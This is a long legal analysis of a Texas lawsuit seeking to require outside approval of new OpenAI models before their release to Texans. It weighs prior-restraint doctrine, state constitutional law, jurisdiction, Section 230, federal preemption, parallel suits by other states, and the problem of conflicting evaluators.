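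Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment should generally protect AI output, partly because it protects listeners as well as speakers. Corbin Barthold's paper for the think tank TechFreedom, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), adds that developers exercise editorial control when, for instance, they decide what a model should refuse, somewhat as an editor decides what a magazine will print. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that protection may cover some outputs but not others.

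A court is unlikely to deny AI systems all free speech protection, because Texas could then forbid ChatGPT to criticise its governor. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech group, warns that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which rejects most free speech objections to AI safety laws, accepts that courts should strike down a ban on criticising the government. It treats AI systems as tools for expression, which receive weaker protection than speech itself.

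The right to receive information is OpenAI's safest basis for the first premise. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. The ruling didn't depend on the foreign authors' rights. OpenAI could likewise defend adult Texans' right to read ChatGPT's answers without claiming those answers, including the harmful ones, as its own speech.

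### Why approval would be a prior restraint

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) closely resembles the Texas request. Minnesota let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances. A prosecutor used the law against *The Saturday Press*, in which Jay Near accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. After finding that the paper had broken the law, a state judge banned Near from publishing another like it. To publish again, he would have had to satisfy the court that his new paper was acceptable.

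The US Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Officials Near had libelled could sue him, but the state could not use the harm done by earlier issues as grounds to censor future ones. The Court left room for exceptions, such as reports of wartime troop movements, obscenity and incitement to violence.

Texas lost a similar case in *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980). A state law let judges bar a cinema from showing obscene films if it had shown them before. The Supreme Court held the law invalid because it allowed an indefinite ban on films that no court had yet found obscene. Under the approval rule, a judge would similarly restrain a future model's answers because earlier models gave harmful ones.

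Mark and Scher expect an approval system for AI models to survive in court if it has clear standards and fair procedures. They distinguish an outright ban on publication from an "administrative" prior restraint, which lets people speak once they have a licence. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

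The procedures come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship system lacked three safeguards. Later cases also required definite standards.

| Safeguard | What it requires | The Texas clause, as quoted by Bot Mutiny |
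|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Any delay before a court rules must be short and fixed | No deadline |
| Burden of proof | The censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected | The model stays blocked until the evaluator approves it |
| Prompt judicial review | A judge must decide quickly | No procedure for challenging a refusal |
| Definite standards | The decision-maker must have clear criteria | "Safety guardrails", with no pass mark |

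The clause as quoted contains none of the safeguards. Texas can reply that the trial judge would already be supervising the injunction, so OpenAI could ask for a ruling at any time. It can also cite *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about the city's licences for sex shops. Three justices thought that Dallas didn't have to go to court itself after refusing a licence, partly because a business that needs one has a strong reason to sue, as OpenAI would. But those justices still required a deadline for the decision and prompt access to a court.

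A deadline that satisfied *Freedman* might be too short for a serious review. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to start a case over allegedly obscene pictures, and the courts 60 days to finish it. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will take six weeks, and Apollo Research's will take four months. An evaluator could probably run a fixed set of safety tests in 14 days, but not study a new model in depth.

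Even with better procedures, Texas would be blocking models for being "inadequately guarded", which is not an unprotected category of speech. A film censor who follows *Freedman* must eventually prove that the film is obscene, and obscenity has no constitutional protection. The censor can also watch the whole film, while an evaluator can only sample a model's possible answers. Refusing to approve a model because it gives bad advice about suicide would also block its answers about algebra, tax and Texas politics.

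Texas could avoid the *Freedman* requirements by showing that its order isn't based on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city didn't have to meet those requirements when issuing permits for large events in a park, because officials weren't judging anyone's message. An evaluator would have to read and judge ChatGPT's answers, so this exception probably doesn't apply.

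### What could overcome the presumption

The government rarely overcomes the presumption against a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a catastrophic one.

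The petition cites actual deaths, but they involve models that OpenAI has already released. The approval rule would leave those models available and block only their replacements. To show that the rule prevents immediate harm, Texas would need evidence that the next model will be more dangerous than the current one. The next model may be safer, as the GPT-5 update was in OpenAI's tests of conversations about suicide.

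Even if a court treated the rule as an ordinary restriction on the content of speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny. Texas would have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest, such as preventing suicides, and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Mark and Scher note that a rule can pass without being perfectly tailored. But a rule that holds back every answer to every adult, without listing any dangers, is far from narrowly tailored.

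### Why Texas law may be stricter

The Texas constitution gives everyone the liberty to speak, write or publish opinions on any subject, "being responsible for the abuse of that privilege". Texas judges have read this to mean that punishing speakers afterwards is preferable to silencing them in advance.

In *Davenport v. Garcia* (1992), the Texas Supreme Court cancelled an order that stopped people involved in a toxic waste lawsuit from discussing it publicly. The court held that the state constitution protects speech more broadly than the First Amendment in some respects. A judge could impose such an order only to prevent "imminent and irreparable harm" to the judicial process, and only if no less restrictive measure would work. A judge who applied a similar test to OpenAI would have to ask whether warnings, penalties or changes to particular features could protect Texans without holding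 back new models.

*Kinney v. Barnes* (2014) helps OpenAI even more. Robert Kinney, a legal recruiter, sued a former employer who had accused him online of taking part in a kickback scheme. He sought an injunction that would apply only if he proved at trial that the accusation was defamatory. The Texas Supreme Court held that a judge could then order the employer to delete the statement, but could not forbid him to repeat it. The court reasoned that a ban on one sentence would be easy to evade by rewording it, while a broader ban would prohibit lawful speech too.

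If Texas judges can't ban a sentence that a jury has already found false and harmful, they will need a good reason to ban the unknown output of a future model. Texas can argue that *Kinney* is different because it concerned one person's opinion of another, not a commercial product. It can also cite *Operation Rescue v. Planned Parenthood*, a 1998 case about protests at abortion clinics, in which the same court saw no reason to judge injunctions on speech by a stricter standard than the federal one. The Texas constitution may therefore add less to federal protection of speech than *Davenport* suggests.

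State law could still decide the case. If OpenAI won on the Texas constitution alone, the US Supreme Court normally couldn't review the decision.

### Regulating a product's safety

Texas can argue that its purpose is to make a product safer, not to control which opinions ChatGPT expresses. The *Lawfare* article on AI safety laws compares such laws to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies, because its purpose is to prevent wildfires. The article defends a 2024 California bill aimed at models that could help cause disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and argues that courts should apply a fairly lenient test to safety rules of this kind.

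The analogy works best when an AI agent takes actions, such as breaking into a computer or emptying a bank account, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading its words. Most of the harms in the Texas petition come from how users respond to what they read, as when a user believes false advice about drugs or comes to feel that ChatGPT loves them. An evaluator who tests for those harms is judging what the answers say and how people will react to them.

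Courts have also treated some published information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability law to the ideas in a book, but said aviation charts were different because pilots use them as technical tools. Texas would compare ChatGPT's advice on mixing kratom with Xanax to a faulty aviation chart, while OpenAI would compare it to the mushroom book.

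Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, letting product liability claims proceed where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app and not the ideas in its conversations. This approach would help Texas obtain orders about age checks, notifications or break reminders, but it gives less support to a review of everything a model might write.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

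Federal agencies approve new drugs and aircraft designs before companies can sell them, and Texas can ask why AI models should be different. Mark and Scher use both systems as examples for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, then certifies that the manufacturer can reproduce it.

AI models mostly produce words and pictures, so film censorship is a closer comparison than the approval of drugs or aircraft, which don't communicate with anyone. The Constitution required film censors to follow the *Freedman* safeguards. Mark and Scher also assume that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve AI models, whereas Texas relies on a general consumer protection law.

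The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that politicians dislike, and that the risk is greater for a product people use to express themselves. A federal dispute in June 2026 shows how much power such a regulator would have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the Trump administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause its newest models. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. This doesn't prove retaliation, but OpenAI would certainly raise that concern in Texas, where the attorney general who brought the case had campaign support from Elon Musk, OpenAI's rival.

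### Deceptive advertising

The Supreme Court said in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. In 1976 it had suggested that the rule against prior restraints might not apply to advertising. If OpenAI falsely advertises a model as safe for teenagers, Texas can stop the advertisement without rebutting any of the four premises.

This argument doesn't extend to the model. Commercial speech is mainly speech that proposes a sale, and selling access to words doesn't turn all of them into advertising. Newspaper articles have full protection even though the newspaper is sold. Some of ChatGPT's answers do come closer to advertising, such as a false description of its safety features given to someone deciding whether to subscribe. A judge could address those answers separately, without having an evaluator hold back the rest.

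### Orders that follow a finding of guilt

Texas's lawyers can argue that the approval rule would apply only to OpenAI, and only because a court had found that OpenAI broke the law, so it isn't a general licensing requirement for AI companies. In *Madsen*, the abortion clinic case, the Supreme Court observed that an injunction isn't necessarily a prior restraint if a judge issues it because of past unlawful conduct and leaves the speaker other ways to convey the message. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Court upheld an order against a newspaper that had illegally sorted job advertisements by sex.

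Both orders covered much less than the approval rule would. The *Madsen* protesters could say what they liked a short distance away, and the newspaper only had to stop repeating something that officials had found illegal. In *Near*, *Vance* and *Kinney*, the orders issued or sought were based on past wrongs, but the courts still refused to let judges control future speech.

The argument also fails for the temporary injunction, which would come before any finding that OpenAI broke the law.

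### Two orders with a better chance

A judge could require test results for new models without requiring approval before release. For example, an order could let OpenAI release a model in Texas at any time but require an outside tester to run a fixed set of conversations about self-harm with it. OpenAI would have to publish the failure rate and the method within 60 days of release. The order would not be a prior restraint, because nobody could use it to stop the release.

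An order to publish test results would raise a different First Amendment question, because it would compel OpenAI to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information to prevent deception. In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Texas had not met that standard with a law requiring booksellers to rate books for sexual content if they wanted to sell to public schools. The ratings required judgment, so they were not purely factual. An order to publish "12 failures in 30,000 test conversations" would therefore be much easier to defend than an order to label a model "unsafe for teenagers".

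The number would still depend on what the tester counted as a failure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. Texas would have a stronger case if the disclosure corrected a safety claim OpenAI had made in its own advertising.

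The other order would keep a short delay but limit it to minors and self-harm. Adults would get each new model immediately. Before OpenAI could release the model to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, an evaluator would have 14 days to test whether it gives instructions for suicide or self-harm. If the evaluator didn't object in that time, OpenAI could release the model to minors. To extend the delay, Texas would have to prove to a judge that the new model failed the test more often than the one minors already had.

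| | Texas's approval rule | Testing with publication | Self-harm review for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it delay a release? | Yes, for everyone and without limit | No | Yes, for minors and for 14 days unless a judge extends it |
| Does it have *Freedman*'s safeguards? | None in the quoted clause | Not needed | Yes |
| Main free speech risk | Prior restraint | Compelled speech | Prior restraint, especially under *Kinney* |
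| Likely result | OpenAI wins | Texas has a good chance | Uncertain |

The review for minors would still restrain speech that young people have some right to receive, but it has the advantage of targeting speech the state may be able to forbid. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), about a nurse who urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, including with words. Instructions for a specific person who intends to die come much closer to assistance than a sympathetic conversation about despair. A Texas judge wouldn't have to follow that ruling, but it would help the evaluator define what counts as a failure.

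The judge could narrow the delay further by applying it only to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model in 2025, so it has experience with this kind of routing. A teenager could use the new model for algebra on the day of its release, while ChatGPT kept using the older one for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts. The system would misclassify some messages, but the order itself would no longer delay speech unrelated to the danger.

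## Federal law, other states and the borders of Texas

A judge who rejected the free speech objection would still face limits from outside Texas. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and sells the same product across the country. Other states are also suing it, and the federal government has its own AI policy.

### Power over OpenAI and Altman

A court can bind only defendants over whom it has personal jurisdiction. A company must always answer suits where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI means Delaware and California. Elsewhere, a plaintiff has to show that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the claims relate to that business.

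Texas can probably show both. In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), people hurt in crashes sued Ford in their home states over cars it had first sold elsewhere. The US Supreme Court let the suits proceed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in those states. OpenAI sells subscriptions directly to Texans.

The Texas Supreme Court took a similar view in *State v. Volkswagen* (2023), where the state accused two German carmakers of altering emissions software in cars that Texans already owned. The court held that Texas judges could hear the case even though the companies had planned the changes for the whole American market. Engineers outside Texas likewise prepare new ChatGPT models for the whole country, including Texans.

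Netflix is contesting jurisdiction in another of Paxton's Collin County cases. Its lawyers argue that the court can't rule on decisions that executives made 1,700 miles away, according to the newsletter Next TMT. That argument is weak for a service that Texans pay for and use at home, but stronger for decisions that stay inside a company, such as the Kenvue dividend or OpenAI's internal experiments.

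Altman has a better chance than OpenAI of avoiding jurisdiction in Texas, because a court must consider each defendant's own ties to the state. Texas would need to show that he aimed false statements at Texans or personally directed the company's conduct in the state. An interview for a national audience may not be enough.

He would have to raise the objection before any other defence. If he lost, he could appeal immediately, which would normally delay the trial. Winning would protect him from penalties but do little to stop the approval rule, since an injunction against a company also binds its officers once they know about it.

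### Moving the case to federal court

A defendant can move a state case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there, and normally has 30 days after receiving the petition to do so. Companies often rely on diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a suit it brings under its own law usually stays in state court.

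In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected one argument for moving a state's lawsuit to federal court. Mississippi had accused makers of LCD screens of fixing prices and sought restitution for its residents. A 2005 federal law allows federal courts to hear "mass actions", in which at least 100 people bring claims for money together, and the manufacturers argued that the many buyers were the real plaintiffs. The Court held that the law counts only the plaintiffs named in the suit. Mississippi was the only one, as Texas is in the OpenAI case.

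A state-law claim can also belong in federal court if it depends on a substantial and disputed question of federal law. OpenAI made this argument in Florida, whose complaint refers to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that restricts collecting data from children under 13. Florida replied that COPPA was only one of several theories behind a state claim and that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

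The federal court sent Florida's case back to state court in September. It found that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that complete preemption didn't apply, according to Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under that rare doctrine, a federal law governs a subject so fully that even a state claim counts as federal.

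The attempt still delayed Florida's case by about three months. The state had called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay it, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

OpenAI has fewer grounds to contest where the Texas case is heard, because the state's children's privacy count rests on the SCOPE Act and its petition disclaims federal claims. In an earlier case, Florida sued Meta under COPPA, a federal law. A federal judge ruled that such claims generally belong where the defendant is located, and that Florida would have to refile its COPPA claim somewhere like Northern California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*.

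OpenAI could also try to move the case to federal court on the separate ground that it was acting under a federal officer. It sells services to federal agencies and lets government scientists test its models. But in *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a tobacco company couldn't use this ground merely because a federal agency closely supervised how it tested cigarettes. Voluntary tests of ChatGPT connect OpenAI to the government less closely than that supervision connected the tobacco company.

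States don't always win these disputes. In August 2025, a federal judge refused to return Florida's suit against Snap to state court. The judge also refused to bar children from Snapchat while the case was pending, finding that the Florida law behind the request was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025).

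A federal defence alone doesn't move a case from state to federal court. If the case against OpenAI stays in Collin County, a state judge will be the first to decide whether the First Amendment or any other federal law forbids the approval rule. Federal courts below the Supreme Court would probably never review that decision.

### Blocking one state

The approval clause covers release "to Texas users", so OpenAI could comply by releasing a model only outside Texas. It has staggered releases by region before. It launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in most of Europe more than two months later.

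To block a single state, OpenAI would have to work out where each user is. The usual method is to look up the internet address of the user's device in a database of locations. This is much less reliable for states than for countries, partly because a phone company may route a customer's traffic through another state. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 over an age verification law, it also cut off some people outside the state because of such routing. Conversely, people inside a blocked state can keep their access by using software that hides their location.

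OpenAI could also use billing addresses and phone location data, but the order would have to define a Texas user. A Dallas student at a college in Oklahoma has a Texas billing address, while a Californian changing planes in Houston has a Texas location. If ten million people used ChatGPT in Texas and OpenAI correctly identified 98% of them, the other 200,000 would still get the unapproved model. A workable order would therefore require reasonable blocking measures rather than a perfect block.

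OpenAI might prefer to delay a model everywhere rather than only in Texas. Otherwise it would have to fix faults in two versions of ChatGPT and keep an older model running for Texas after retiring it elsewhere. A business customer with offices in Austin and Denver would also want its staff to have the same tools. A refusal in Texas would attract publicity, and releasing the model in the other 49 states the next day would look bad.

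But OpenAI would risk less revenue by withholding a new model only from Texas than by delaying it worldwide. If Texas supplied 3% of ChatGPT's roughly $2 billion in monthly revenue, a share assumed here for illustration, blocking the model there would put at most $60 million a month at risk, and probably much less, since Texans would keep the older model. A worldwide delay would put all $2 billion at risk while competitors released their own models. OpenAI would probably block only Texas if the review took months, but might delay the release worldwide if it took two weeks. The calculation would change if California and Florida adopted the same rule, because the three states together have more than a quarter of the country's people.

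OpenAI could argue that such an order burdens commerce in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden it too heavily. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa build their barns.

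The Supreme Court upheld the law. It rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has large practical effects in other states, and noted that California treated its own farmers the same way. The approval rule would similarly control what OpenAI offers in Texas without favouring any Texan company. If OpenAI also delayed a model in Ohio, that would be its own business decision, much like a farmer's decision to rebuild every barn instead of separating the pigs bound for California.

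OpenAI has one argument left after *Ross*. Under an older test, a court can strike down even a neutral rule if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. The justices split over how to apply that test to the pork law in *Ross*, but most of them thought the test survived. OpenAI could argue that a rule without a deadline or a passing standard imposes a heavy burden for an uncertain benefit. Texas would answer that protecting people from suicide is a weightier interest than animal welfare.

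The words "to Texas users" matter because the Supreme Court said in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not impose economic sanctions to change a company's lawful conduct in other states. An order that stopped OpenAI from building a model in San Francisco or selling it in Ohio would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge than one limited to what Texans can use.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

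Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information provided by someone else, and it overrides state laws that conflict with it. The Fifth Circuit used it against the SCOPE Act's filtering rule.

Section 230's protection depends on who created the text. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider and can't use Section 230 for it. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, so the natural reading is that OpenAI at least helped create them. At a 2023 hearing in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and isn't protected. His remark has no legal force, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

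OpenAI counters that a model learned everything it writes from other people's text and responds to the user's own request. By that reasoning, a human columnist's writing would also count as other people's, since columnists learn from books and answer readers' letters. The argument is stronger for text that ChatGPT merely passes on. If a user asks it to search the web and it quotes a forum post word for word, someone else provided the information. A summary falls in between, especially if the model introduces a mistake.

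Section 230 helps OpenAI even less against the deception claims, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements. It might protect ChatGPT's search results from an order limiting harmful answers, but it is a poor defence against the approval rule, which concerns OpenAI's own model.

### What the president and Congress have done

OpenAI argues more broadly that one national policy should govern AI models. President Trump signed an executive order supporting that idea in December 2025. The order required the US attorney general to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, for example by arguing that the laws burden interstate commerce or that existing federal rules override them.

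The order also told officials to recommend that Congress preempt state AI laws, except lawful state rules on child safety. This exception limits only what the White House proposes to Congress, and does not tell the task force to avoid child safety cases. Even if Congress adopted the exception, it would fit the request to bar minors much better than the approval rule, which covers adults.

An executive order can't displace Texas law on its own. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not the president's instructions to his staff. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which Texas won. President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners who had not been informed of their right to consular help. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the president could not make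 the ruling binding domestic law without Congress.

The task force could still ask a federal court to block a Texas injunction, or support OpenAI in the existing case. Either way, its arguments would have to rest on the Constitution or a federal statute, and OpenAI can already make those arguments. The DTPA is also an awkward target for a campaign against AI laws, because it is a general consumer protection law that covers products such as used cars.

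As of mid-2026, the president had recently postponed an order that would have increased federal oversight of AI, and his advisers disagreed about how strict to be, according to *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* (2026). Under a 2026 executive order, reviews of new models before release are voluntary.

OpenAI can argue that Texas would make compulsory what the federal government deliberately left voluntary. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where a federal regulation had intentionally let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require boat propeller guards did not stop a widower from suing the manufacturer. A decision not to regulate usually leaves the states free to act. A voluntary programme looks more like *Sprietsma*,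 and the 2026 order, unlike the rule in *Geier*, isn't a regulation made under a statute.

Only Congress could settle the matter, and as of December 2026 it has not passed a preemption bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into that year's defence bill also failed. Some members want stricter federal rules instead. A bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. If it passed, Texas would find it harder to justify a separate evaluator, because OpenAI could point to a federal statute on the same subject.

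### What other states want from OpenAI

States were already investigating OpenAI when Texas sued. On June 12, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena requires OpenAI to provide information and does not restrict its conduct, but that information could become evidence in many later suits.

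Florida had sued eleven days earlier. Its complaint has ten counts, including deception, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The nuisance claim could give a Florida judge more flexible powers than the DTPA gives a Texas judge. The requested orders listed in the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* include limits on collecting minors' data and a ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, but not approval of new models.

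Florida went further on September 28, less than four weeks before Texas sued. Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also targets the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

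News accounts describe Florida's central request differently. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls it a demand for "third-party guardrails", while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* refers to "independent safety approvals". Third-party guardrails might mean rules that an outsider writes or checks, without a decision on each model. Under either description, the request covers development, so it applies to work inside OpenAI's offices that the Texas clause doesn't cover. It is therefore better suited to addressing accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which Florida cites, but more open to the objection that a state may not govern conduct outside its borders.

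Florida also uses Altman's public statements in favour of slowing down, arguing in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI can reply that supporting a rule for every company doesn't mean consenting to an order against OpenAI alone. No ruling on the motion has appeared in news coverage so far.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bot Mutiny reports that they filed separately in their own courts. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

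| Suit | Main orders sought | Outside approval of new models |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June complaint | End false safety claims; limit collection of minors' data | None in EPIC's list |
| Florida, September motion | Bar minors; change ChatGPT's manner; control development | Independent guardrails, possibly including approval |
| Eight states, October | Safeguards for ChatGPT, mainly for children | None in press accounts |
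| Texas, October | Bar minors; limit answers and design | Yes, before release to Texans |

California sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Jurisdiction and distant effects pose little problem for California because OpenAI has its headquarters there, and the company has already made promises to the state about its safety committee. If any state court can supervise how OpenAI develops models, a court in San Francisco has the best claim to do so.

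Private groups are seeking the most drastic order. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. Because it names five developers, it partly avoids OpenAI's objection to rules for a single company.

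Unlike an attorney general, the nonprofits can sue under that California law only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the practice, so the groups may be able to sue. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an entire line of research because of harms that mostly haven't happened.

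### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose judges in Texas and Florida both required new models to be approved before release in their states, but chose different evaluators. Each evaluator runs the same 30,000 test conversations on a new model and finds three harmful answers, a rate of 1 in 10,000. The Texas evaluator accepts any rate below 1 in 5,000, while the Florida evaluator accepts only rates below 1 in 20,000. Texas therefore approves the model and Florida refuses it, although neither evaluator has made a mistake.

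OpenAI could obey both orders by releasing the model in Texas and withholding it in Florida. This would be inconvenient, but companies often sell products in one state that another forbids. But if the Florida order also covered development, OpenAI would have to stop work on the model everywhere, and the Texas approval would be useless.

Disagreements between evaluators about what a good answer looks like would be harder to manage. If a user writes that he can't see the point of going on, the Texas evaluator might fail a model that ends the conversation before the user agrees to call a crisis line. The Florida evaluator, applying an order against prolonging conversations, might fail a model that keeps him talking. One set of instructions couldn't satisfy both. OpenAI could give the model different instructions in each state, but each evaluator would then have approved a slightly different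 product.

A Texas judge and a Florida judge couldn't overrule each other. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), a Michigan court had forbidden a former GM engineer to testify against the company, but the US Supreme Court held that this order couldn't stop a Missouri court from hearing his testimony in a case brought by other people. Texas's approval of a model likewise couldn't oblige a Florida judge to allow the model in Florida. Appeals would go through each state's own courts, and the US Supreme Court could review only questions of federal law.

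More evaluators would also mean more mistaken refusals. If each wrongly refused one good model in ten, and their mistakes were independent, a good model would pass two evaluators 81% of the time. With ten evaluators, one each for Texas, Florida and the eight states that sued in October, it would pass them all only 35% of the time. In practice, evaluators would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the chance of passing all ten would be higher.

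The states could avoid most of this by agreeing on one evaluator and one set of tests. Attorneys general routinely negotiate with one another when they settle with a company together, which judges in different states can't easily do. A joint settlement could let one review count in every participating state, and each attorney general could keep the right to go to court if a model later proved dangerous.
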